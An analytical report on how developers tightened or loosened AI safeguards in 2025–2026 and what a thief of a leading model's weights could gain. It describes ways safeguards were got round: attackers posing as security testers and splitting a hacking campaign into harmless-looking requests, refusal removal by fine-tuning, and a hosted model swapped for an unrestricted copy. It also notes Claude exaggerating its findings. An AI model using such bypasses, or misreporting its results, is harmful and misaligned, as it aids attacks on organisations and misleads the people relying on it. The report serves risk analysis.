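Anthropic also changed how it described its 85% figure for biology. In August, the figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These quantities could be quite different, since the first also counts requests that the classifier correctly stopped.

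Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Two successive falls of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks (0.4 × 0.4), but this is only a rough guide because the September figure covers Claude Code alone and the November figure covers three products.

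The models became more capable over the same months that blocks fell. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as stronger at cybersecurity than any model it had released before. Mythos 5.2 then rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

A more accurate classifier can stop the same attacks while interrupting fewer honest people, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. The permission to look for vulnerabilities, by contrast, reflects Anthropic's decision to allow a whole type of work it had blocked before.

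In September, Anthropic tightened one safeguard, again in response to a known technique. Distillers could extract the model's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method that was publicly documented. Anthropic blocked this for new API accounts and planned to extend the block to everyone with later models.

### Attackers who built their own scaffold

The clearest case of a developer tightening safeguards after outsiders got more out of a hosted model dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers, who Anthropic believes were working for the Chinese state, broke into a few of them.

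The attackers built software that connected Claude Code to hacking tools, most of them ordinary open-source programs. The software divided an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave each job to a separate copy of Claude. It also stored the results and decided when to start the next stage.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking around a network to breaking in. According to Anthropic, they had to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In an operation Anthropic had reported a few months earlier, people still directed the work closely.

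Claude often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret. The attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

The attackers in this case combined a better scaffold with a way around the model's safeguards. They told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences. They would not have needed that story with a model that had no safeguards, but the software that stored results and coordinated the stages would still have been useful. Dividing the work into small jobs made a long operation manageable and also made each request look innocent.

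It is unknown how much the scaffold added, because nobody has published a comparison of the attackers' system and plain Claude Code on the same targets. Anthropic attributed the attack to three developments of the previous year: models had become more intelligent, could act in long loops, and had access to tools. The greater intelligence came from new weights, and the ability to act in long loops also came partly from training.

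Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned victims and the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems for detecting automated attacks early. It did not say what the classifiers now blocked or how many honest users they affected. Professional security testers probably faced the greatest risk of being blocked, because the attackers had pretended to be security testers.

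An attack like this would be hard for a classifier to detect if it checks one request at a time, because every piece seems harmless. The 30-day data retention that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 addresses that problem, though the company didn't present it as a response to this case.

### An OpenAI model with new tools

OpenAI applied stricter safeguards when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent combined two earlier products, a research assistant and a system that operates a web browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its tools include a visual browser, a terminal that runs code with limited internet access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI added protections against the new risks from the terminal and the larger number of users.

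OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as reaching its High threshold in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for a launch, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* mentions extra safeguards that followed from this decision, including automatic refusals of requests about biological weapons and live monitoring of what users asked and what the agent did. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI also had the biosecurity organisation SecureBio test the model and offered rewards to people who found ways past the biological safeguards.

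ChatGPT agent ran on a newly trained model from the same family as OpenAI's o3, so the weights had changed along with the tools. The tighter safeguards therefore can't be attributed to the new tools alone.

OpenAI acted as a precaution. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* summarised the model's test performance as similar to that of earlier models such as o3, while Transformer noted that it appeared more dangerous on certain tests.

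OpenAI then took the same precautions with the reasoning version of GPT-5. This suggests that agent tools were only part of the reason for them, and that OpenAI thought its newest models in general were getting close to the threshold.

*Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof. Acting early is sensible for safety, but it makes the second claim harder to test. If a company tightens safeguards before anyone has measured a rise in capability, the record can show only that the company feared one.

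### What triggered each change

The table lists the changes by date. "Same weights" means people could have been getting more out of a model already in use.

| Date | Change | Trigger | More capability from the same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI applies High biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent | A new model with new tools | No, the weights were new |
| September 2025 onwards | Anthropic bans accounts and improves its cyber classifiers | Observed misuse, with the attackers' own scaffold and a bypass | Probably, by an unknown amount |
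| June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers and 30-day data retention | A new, more capable model | No, the weights were new |
| June 11, 2026 | Hidden safeguards become visible | Complaints from users | No |
| July 1, 2026 | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | A bypass and government pressure | No |
| August 7, 2026 | Biology classifier becomes narrower | False alarms and a better classifier | No |
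| September 1, 2026 | Finding vulnerabilities allowed, distillation made harder | Customer feedback, a known distillation technique and a new model | No, the weights were new |
| November 9, 2026 | Fewer blocks in cybersecurity and biology | A new model with more precise safeguards | No, the weights were new |

Only the Claude Code case fits the second claim closely, but Anthropic was reacting to an actual attack. None of these changes followed the publication of a better scaffold or a new test showing that an old model could do more than its developer had thought. The evidence much better supports a broader claim, that developers tighten safeguards when they see a new danger, whatever its source. New models, bypasses and misuse have all led them to do so.

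Gains from the same weights may have been too small to require a response. METR and others found that leading models gain little in programming from a change of scaffold, although the UK's AI Security Institute found large gains in hacking when models could use more computation. New models may also arrive too quickly for developers to need a separate response for older ones. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 12 weeks, and Fable 5.2 came 10 weeks later. If outsiders had improved Fable 5 a little over the summer, Anthropic could have dealt with it while preparing the safeguards for Fable 5.1, and would not have announced the reason separately.

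Blocking a wide range of requests to Fable 5 may also have made further tightening unnecessary. A developer that blocks almost all biology requests from release has already covered most of what people might later learn to do with the model in that field. Starting with narrow classifiers would require the developer to react more often.

Eight changes by two companies are a small sample, and most come from Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of its safeguards. A company can adjust a classifier without telling anyone, so unannounced responses to better scaffolds could be common. The published reasons for changes may also be incomplete. Anthropic described the June bypass as minor and then built a classifier to stop it, and outsiders can't tell how much of that decision came from its own engineers and how much from the need to end the government's order.

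News reports are only a partial check, since Poireault, Constantin and Pogorelec took their main figures from Anthropic. Willison's posts are more useful in one respect, because they preserve the original wording of Anthropic's description of the hidden safeguards, which the company replaced when it changed the safeguards.

### What honest users pay

False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and, nearly always, the harmful one. Making the classifier stricter would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless requests. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier, which takes time to build, and a company in a hurry to release a model may not want to wait.

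When the model launched, Penn, speaking for Anthropic, accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could and improve the safeguards later.

When the safeguards intercept a request, most people get an answer from a weaker model instead. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. Opus 4.8 had completed the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's safeguards intercepted. Some of the 5-point gap could be chance, and a user who does no security work would lose less. On another test, of office work on a computer, an intercepted task counted as a complete failure.

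People who work in security or biology can apply for access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's two verification programmes. Those approved avoid the false alarms, but not everyone is eligible. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only some US organisations could use it, so a hospital laboratory in another country had to use the weaker model. By November Anthropic had expanded both programmes, and business customers could also use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities.

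The 30-day retention rule also reduced customers' privacy. Some companies had chosen Anthropic on the understanding that it would keep none of their data, and the rule ended that for its strongest models. Customers objected, and with Fable 5.1 the company announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and normally leaves any human review to the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, so Anthropic has suspended one of its June protections for them.

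## Open-weight models as stand-ins for a stolen copy

Anthropic could keep changing Fable 5's safeguards because every request passed through its own service. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall the weights, replace them with a safer version or see what anyone does with them. It can publish a better model later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

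The holder of a stolen copy would be in much the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, so published weights are the nearest case researchers can observe. A company that hosts an open model may add its own filters, but users can avoid them by running the model themselves. Public advances in elicitation also work on open models, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models in Liu and Han's scaffold experiments.

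A developer can't take back weights it has published, so it has to finish its safety work first. It can delay publication to do this, but a developer whose weights are stolen has no such option. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026. Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen the safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime.

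### The Prime Intellect incident

An intrusion in November 2026 showed how little a model loses when someone removes its refusals. The intruder replaced the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model hosted by Prime Intellect, a company that runs open models for customers, with an altered copy that almost never refused a request. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), the altered copy was in place for a little over 53 hours, from early on November 8 until the morning of November 10.

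The company later tested the altered weights on three standard sets of harmful prompts.

| Test | Prompts | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

Scores did not change on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or on τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can use tools and follow rules. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, points out that a customer who checked the service with capability tests like these would have noticed nothing.

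Two tests can't rule out a loss of other abilities, and neither measures skill at hacking or weapons design. Still, the result fits the view that refusal training doesn't remove a model's abilities.

The intruder did not have to steal weights or remove the refusals, because DeepSeek had already published the weights and somebody else had publicly posted a copy with the refusals removed. The difficult part was getting into Prime Intellect's systems. Faisal quotes an email in which OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts like Prime Intellect, told customers that the attacker had administrative access. Prime Intellect has not disclosed how the attacker got it or how many requests the altered model answered.

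Prime Intellect could end the incident because it controlled the machines. It restored the original model and then took the affected cluster out of service. Neither step affected the altered weights the intruder had used, which other people could still run on their own computers.

### Thousands of altered copies

Open-weight models with their safeguards removed are common. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a similar figure of over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but it has become far easier in recent months.

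The count relies on labels, and the same original model can appear many times in different versions and sizes. It is therefore a better measure of how widely people share altered models than of how many dangerous ones exist. Many people who download them presumably just want a model that doesn't lecture them, but some uploaders advertise their versions for cyberattacks. Hugging Face took down one such version of GLM-5.3 in early October and left others up. The alterations also don't always remove every refusal. The maker of another altered GLM-5.3 says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

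Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone already altered copies is a different matter. Someone who stole a private model would have to remove its safeguards, because nobody would have posted an altered version. That is unlikely to stop a group able to steal and run a leading model. If the group published the weights, other people would probably alter and share them, as they do with open-weight models.

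### OpenAI plays the attacker

An altered copy shows what a model will do once it stops refusing, but a determined group could also train it to be better at something dangerous. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous such training could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical attacker with skilled staff, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could afford a lot of extra training but couldn't have built gpt-oss from scratch.

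The researchers first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

The retrained model scored substantially higher than the released one on many biology tests. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model beat human experts, who score about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made training data for that skill. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browser access and the lack of refusals, so a large part of the gain came from ability the model already had.

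The training did little to improve the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model in the comparison, including the retrained one, completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. The researchers tried several other methods, including a better scaffold, but none raised the hacking scores by more than four percentage points.

They give two main reasons. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, which OpenAI had already done a great deal of training to correct. METR had reached a similar view of GPT-4 in 2024.

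Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained versions of gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. The version trained for biology beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests by SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with a browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High.

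OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in reaching this answer, though it gave its hypothetical attacker better training software than almost any real attacker would have. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's potential. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing open models, because many small increases could add up to a dangerous level of capability.

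The study's method applies to theft better than its reassuring result does. A thief who had taken o3 in 2025 would have started with the model that OpenAI's attackers were trying to match. The hacking result is also weak evidence about today's leading models, which no longer have the same trouble staying on track through long tasks.

### What $36 of computing added

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested what an attacker could do with very little money. The Princeton-led team ran its agent on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion weights. The budget was eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The agent got no help from people or stronger models, and its only feedback was whether it had solved each task.

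The main test used 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The unimproved agent solved 58% on average with a single attempt at each. The best use of the budget raised this to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, or about eight more puzzles.

Much of the increase came from repeated attempts. The 58% is for one attempt, while the higher figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Letting the model revise its instructions after each failure worked best, ahead of simply repeating the task.

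Whether this way of counting is fair depends on the target. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can retry as often as they like. But a live website may lock an account after a few failed logins, so the first attempt matters most. Wei and colleagues found that small budgets helped much less in that situation, because improving the first attempt takes more preparation and computing.

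Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but on a live system they would probably be detected.

The Princeton team got a large gain in hacking for $36, while OpenAI got almost none with a budget in the millions. This is partly because OpenAI's scores already counted success in any of 12 attempts, so its starting point included most of the benefit of retrying. The Princeton team also had an older model and easier puzzles, which left more room for improvement. A thief's position would resemble OpenAI's in that the developer of a leading model will already have trained it heavily. But it would also resemble Princeton's, because published scores for a hosted model often come from a single attempt, and a thief can make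 many.

### Older open models with newer scaffolds

The Princeton study also comes close to the missing experiment on gains over time, which would give an old model a newer scaffold. Both Qwen2.5-Coder and the team's basic hacking scaffold date from 2024. In 2025 the team had the model redesign that scaffold over many rounds, testing each version on practice puzzles. With the best new version, the model solved more puzzles in a single attempt than with the original, though results varied a lot from round to round.

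The same weights became more capable after release, and the model did the design work itself. But less than a year separated the two scaffolds, and the team didn't compare its new scaffold with the best that other people had published. The team also trained the model on 33 of the model's own successful attempts, which improved its results on puzzles it had not practised on.

A commercial example is Deep Research, which the search company Perplexity launched in February 2025. It appears to be built on R1, a model DeepSeek had published the month before. Wallace and colleagues included Deep Research in their comparison to estimate how much outsiders could improve an open model by adding web browsing. Perplexity may have retrained the model as well as building software around it, so the effect of the software can't be separated from that of any retraining.

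Neither case is as informative as the dated series of scores for GPT-4 Turbo. Such series are scarce partly because testers concentrate on the newest models. AISI, for example, chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its hacking tests because each might have been the leading open model for hacking when it was released. Retesting an older open model every year with the latest public tools would be a good way to estimate how a stolen copy's capabilities change over time. Open-weight models suit this experiment especially well because the developer can't withdraw them or quietly change them between tests.

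### GLM-5.3 and the lack of known attacks

The model in OpenAI's study was some way behind the leaders. A year later, open models had come much closer. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Z.ai's model after the company had published the weights. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai's extra two weeks of safety work evidently did not produce lasting protections.

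In another test, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In April, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Within five months, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that did nearly as well on this test.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the impression that releasing open models is reckless, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their own systems.

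By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. One might expect to see damage if such a model were so dangerous in the hands of people its developer can't control. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little evidence of damage and takes this as a reason not to ban open models.

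A month is a short time, and such attacks would be hard to identify. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign of September 2025 in detail because the attackers had used its service. Nobody keeps records of what a model does on an attacker's private computers, and the victims may see only ordinary hacking tools. The absence of known cases is some evidence against a sudden wave of attacks, but much weaker evidence against attacks by a few careful groups. Attacks using a stolen model would also be hard to identify, and its holder would have even more reason to hide its use.

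### Safeguards that resist removal

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that still work when an attacker has the weights. Wallace and colleagues expect developers will need safeguards like these to keep publishing models safely if small open models reach the High threshold.

One approach is to train the model so that further training can't easily undo the safeguard. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile training. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined that defence and a similar one, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. They concluded that it is very easy to overestimate how durable such a safeguard is. The holder of a stolen copy needs only one attack that works, and can keep trying new ones for years.

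Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in 2025 with models of about 7 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, far more than earlier defences had. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. A thief can add a search tool to any model, so filtering would help most against threats that depend on knowledge the thief can't easily find.

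OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that mild filtering isn't enough. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several other sets of biology data. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that halving. Wallace and colleagues find this hopeful in one respect, because if having less biology data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much quickly by putting it back.

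Many other proposals don't apply to theft. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites work on fine-tuning methods that preserve a model's refusals even when a customer supplies harmful examples. These methods protect a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the developer runs the training. A thief would fine-tune the stolen copy without them.

### Where the comparison fails

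The best open models are weaker than the best private ones, which are the most worth stealing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open model in June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. A thief who took a newly released leading model would therefore have started perhaps four to six months ahead of anyone using open weights. Experiments on open models are likely to understate what such a thief could do at first.

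A stolen copy would probably also be harder to use than an open-weight model. The developer of an open model publishes instructions for running it, and volunteers adapt it to common hardware, fix faults and share improvements. The Prime Intellect intruder could put the altered DeepSeek model into service without changing anything else in the set-up. A stolen private model may come without instructions and depend on software its developer never released. It could also be expensive to run. Eight hours on one processor was enough to improve a model with 32 billion weights, but a leading model might need several such processors just to answer a question, so each of the Princeton team's methods would cost more.

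Secrecy would also handicap a small group hiding a theft. The group could copy the general methods of people who share altered models on Hugging Face, but it couldn't ask them for help with its particular model without revealing the theft.

Open-weight models and stolen ones may also differ in their built-in safeguards. OpenAI reduced the biology content in gpt-oss's training data and tested whether the model could be made dangerous before releasing it, whereas a company that expects to keep its weights private may rely more on external safeguards. Evidence from open models could then make a stolen one look better protected than it is.

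Developers also choose which models to publish, so the open models available for research are partly a selection of those their developers considered safe enough to release. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because the model did not reach the High threshold even after hostile training. If it had, the company might have kept the weights private, and outsiders would have been unable to study a more dangerous model.

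## What a thief would gain and lack, argued step by step

People can observe what happens to an open-weight model after its release, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a record of a stolen leading model. The nearest public case is from September, when three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) explains that the agencies were describing distillation, which doesn't require the weights. The claim that a thief gets later capability gains without the later safeguards therefore has to be supported by argument.

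### Who has made the argument

In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND made the half of the argument that concerns what a thief can do on the first day. It argued that anyone with the weights could easily misuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring". It put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a task that used ten million tokens would cost no more than $50.

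One reason METR gave for safety margins is that outsiders might keep improving a stolen model after its developer has finished testing it.

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stealing a model with stealing the know-how behind it. Someone with the weights can run and fine-tune the model immediately, without doing any research, while someone with a better training method can use it on one model after another, but only with enough chips, data and engineers. The report counts scaffolds as know-how, but they take unusually few resources to use. It warns that small teams could use fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting methods to get more out of publicly available models, and the same reasoning applies to a stolen one.

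### A worked example

Suppose a thief copies a model that completes 30% of a set of harmful tasks. Over the next year people publish better scaffolds, and with them the same weights complete 38%. The developer then adds a classifier that stops 99% of harmful attempts on its hosted model. Only 1% of attempts get through, and 38% of those succeed, so the success rate on the hosted model is

0.01 × 38% = 0.38%.

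| | Hosted model | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the theft | 30% | 30% |
| With the later public scaffolds | 38% | 38% |
| After the new classifier | 0.38% | 38% |

The thief now succeeds 100 times as often as a customer with the same intentions. The example assumes that the thief has removed the model's refusals and can use the new scaffolds as well as anyone else. It also assumes that a blocked attempt achieves nothing and that the classifier stops skilled and clumsy attackers equally often.

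The numbers are real but come from different sources. The 30% and 38% are GPT-4's scores in METR's 2024 scaffold experiments, and the 99% is for the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026. Most of METR's tasks were ordinary, and the 8-point rise was within the margin of error. Dangerous tasks might leave more or less room for improvement.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. If attackers found another technique that got past the classifier half the time, their success rate on the hosted model would be 19%, and the thief's advantage would shrink from 100-fold to 2-fold.

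Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attacker using the hosted model would need about 180 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, while the thief would have a 62% chance after two. Most attackers would presumably lose their accounts before making that many flagged attempts. But the attempts wouldn't really be independent, because an attacker who found a wording that worked could reuse it. The success rate would then climb back towards 38% until the developer noticed.

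The developer's classifiers are more likely to interrupt a long job than a short one. A classifier that flagged one request in ten would interrupt nearly every job of 50 requests, since the chance of all 50 passing is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got around this by making each request look innocent. So the thief would almost certainly have an advantage, but it could be anything from slight to enormous.

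### The first-day objection

The best argument against the claim is that the later classifier changes nothing for the thief, because the stolen copy never had any of the developer's external safeguards. In the example, the copy's success rate rises from 30% to 38% whether or not the developer adds a classifier, and the hundredfold gap appears only because the hosted model's rate falls. On this view, the copy lost every external safeguard when it was stolen, including those not yet invented, so treating each new one as a further loss is double counting.

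A developer's judgment that a model is safe enough to release may depend on being able to tighten its safeguards later. For example, the developer might accept a success rate of 30% with light safeguards because it can watch how people use the model and tighten the safeguards if the rate passes, say, 35%. Suppose new scaffolds then push the rate past 35% on both the hosted model and a stolen copy. A classifier brings the rate back down on the hosted model, but the stolen copy's rate stays above 35%. The developer lost the ability to add safeguards to that copy when it was stolen, but the loss matters only once capability rises enough that the developer would want to add them.

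This reply is strong when a developer releases a model with light safeguards and plans to add more if necessary. It is weaker for a model like Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with very broad classifiers that it mostly loosened afterwards. Anthropic already relied on those classifiers at release, so a thief would have had a worrying model from the start, and later scaffolds would only have added to the problem. The reply also fails if the gains are too small to have made the developer add safeguards.

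Tighter safeguards on hosted models make a stolen copy more valuable, which could increase demand for stolen copies. Before the classifier was added, a criminal with an ordinary account did as well as the thief and had no reason to want a copy. Afterwards, the copy was 100 times as useful as the account. In a short online post listing reasons to steal model weights, Banerjee suggests that other states might pay more than $100 million for them, though he doubts they would be worth it. For most criminals, though, an open-weight model with its refusals removed would be a much easier substitute.

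### Do new scaffolds suit an old model?

In the example, the thief gets all 8 points from the new public scaffolds. But people will write those scaffolds for the models they are using at the time, so the scaffolds may not suit an older one. In several experiments from 2026, researchers built a scaffold for one model and then gave it to another.

In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) had one AI model study a second model's failed attempts to repair software vulnerabilities and then rewrite the second model's scaffold. A scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. It raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but a scaffold built for Gemma raised it by 32.2.

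Each model gained most from its own scaffold because the models failed in different ways. In 45% of its attempts, Gemma-4-31B ran out of time or steps before submitting anything, usually because it was repeating the same command. A smaller Gemma model stopped too early, often with a wrong repair or none. The larger model's scaffold interrupted its loops, while the smaller model's scaffold added an instruction not to finish until a test had passed. Neither change would help much with the other model's problem.

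The results in *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) were no better for the thief. The researchers developed ten scaffolds with one model, then tried them on Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The average change was close to zero, and eight of the ten lowered DeepSeek's score, mostly by a point or two that could be chance. The test resembles a thief's situation quite closely, since the scaffolds date from 2026 and the two models from 2025.

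One scaffold did raise Qwen's score, from 13.9% to 21.0%, by giving it a proper editing tool. Without the tool, Qwen edited files by typing long commands and often got the quotation marks wrong, so those repairs were not applied. Fixes for such basic faults seem to work on any model that has the fault.

Other experiments found that scaffolds carry over well:

- *MemoHarness* (2026) gave a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex to six other models, and all six improved, by 10 points on average.
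- In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%.
- In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised GLM-5 by 17.3 points on programming tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 by only 2.6.

The gains varied widely, and the leading model in the last comparison gained little, which is a bad sign for a thief, who would presumably have stolen a leading model. In *MemoHarness*, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, gained the least, at 4 points. The paper suggests that GPT-4.1 may already have been well set up. An old model might also be less able to use tools designed for newer ones, so a stolen copy would have less to gain as it aged.

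The thief could also have the opposite problem if the developer had trained the stolen model inside a private scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) developed a model and its scaffold together, then tested the model in a different, minimal scaffold. One version, trained on worked examples, solved 35.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite in its own scaffold and 24.7% in the minimal one, where it ended 155 of the 300 tasks without submitting a repair. A version trained by reinforcement learning, the method that leading developers now rely on, still solved 36.7% in the minimal scaffold, so the loss seems to depend on the type of training.

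A poor fit between the scaffold and the model is also cheap to correct. For Gemma-4-31B, another model rewrote the scaffold in 85 minutes for about $22. The thief would also have to pay for several hundred trial runs of the stolen model, which could cost far more if the model is large. The rewrite works best when a stronger model does it. Gemma gained only 6.5 points when it rewrote its own scaffold.

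A newer hosted model could do the rewriting, but not for every purpose. Lbath and colleagues were repairing vulnerabilities, which a hosted model will normally help with. Someone who wanted a scaffold for attacking computers would face the newer model's classifiers and might have to use an open-weight model instead. Even so, the 8 points in the example look achievable for a competent group, though they would take some work and wouldn't come automatically with each new public scaffold.

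### Know-how that stays with the developer

According to Banerjee, the weights reveal the model's architecture but not much else about how the developer made it. If the model was trained on the company's internal documents, however, the thief could ask it about them. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the company's methods too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such methods are hard to keep secret because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A new way of wording prompts may take only a few sentences to describe, while a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The 20 experts the researchers consulted thought leaks through people were feasible for attackers at every skill level.

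The small tricks are therefore the most likely to leak, and many of them are what a thief needs to get more out of a finished model. A training system would be harder to steal and would mainly help the thief build a new model. Some methods also stay valuable for only a few weeks before somebody else discovers them. Secrecy is more likely to delay the thief's gains than to prevent them.

### Running costs and age

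A thief needs hardware to run a stolen model, even if running it is as cheap as RAND's estimate suggests. Banerjee thinks a state like Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A shortage of chips would also limit how many people could use the copy, but that would matter much less to an intelligence service with a short list of targets.

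A thief would also gain from only part of the tenfold yearly drop in prices that Gundlach and colleagues report. Some of that drop comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation, whereas the holder of an old, large model benefits only from cheaper hardware and better software for running the model.

Meanwhile, open-weight models catch up. Suppose that on the day of the theft the best one completes 20% of the tasks in the example, compared with the stolen model's 30%. New open models and new scaffolds together raise the open score by 2 points a month. The stolen copy improves only through new scaffolds, which add 8 points over the year, or two-thirds of a point a month. The open models would match it after seven and a half months, at 35%.

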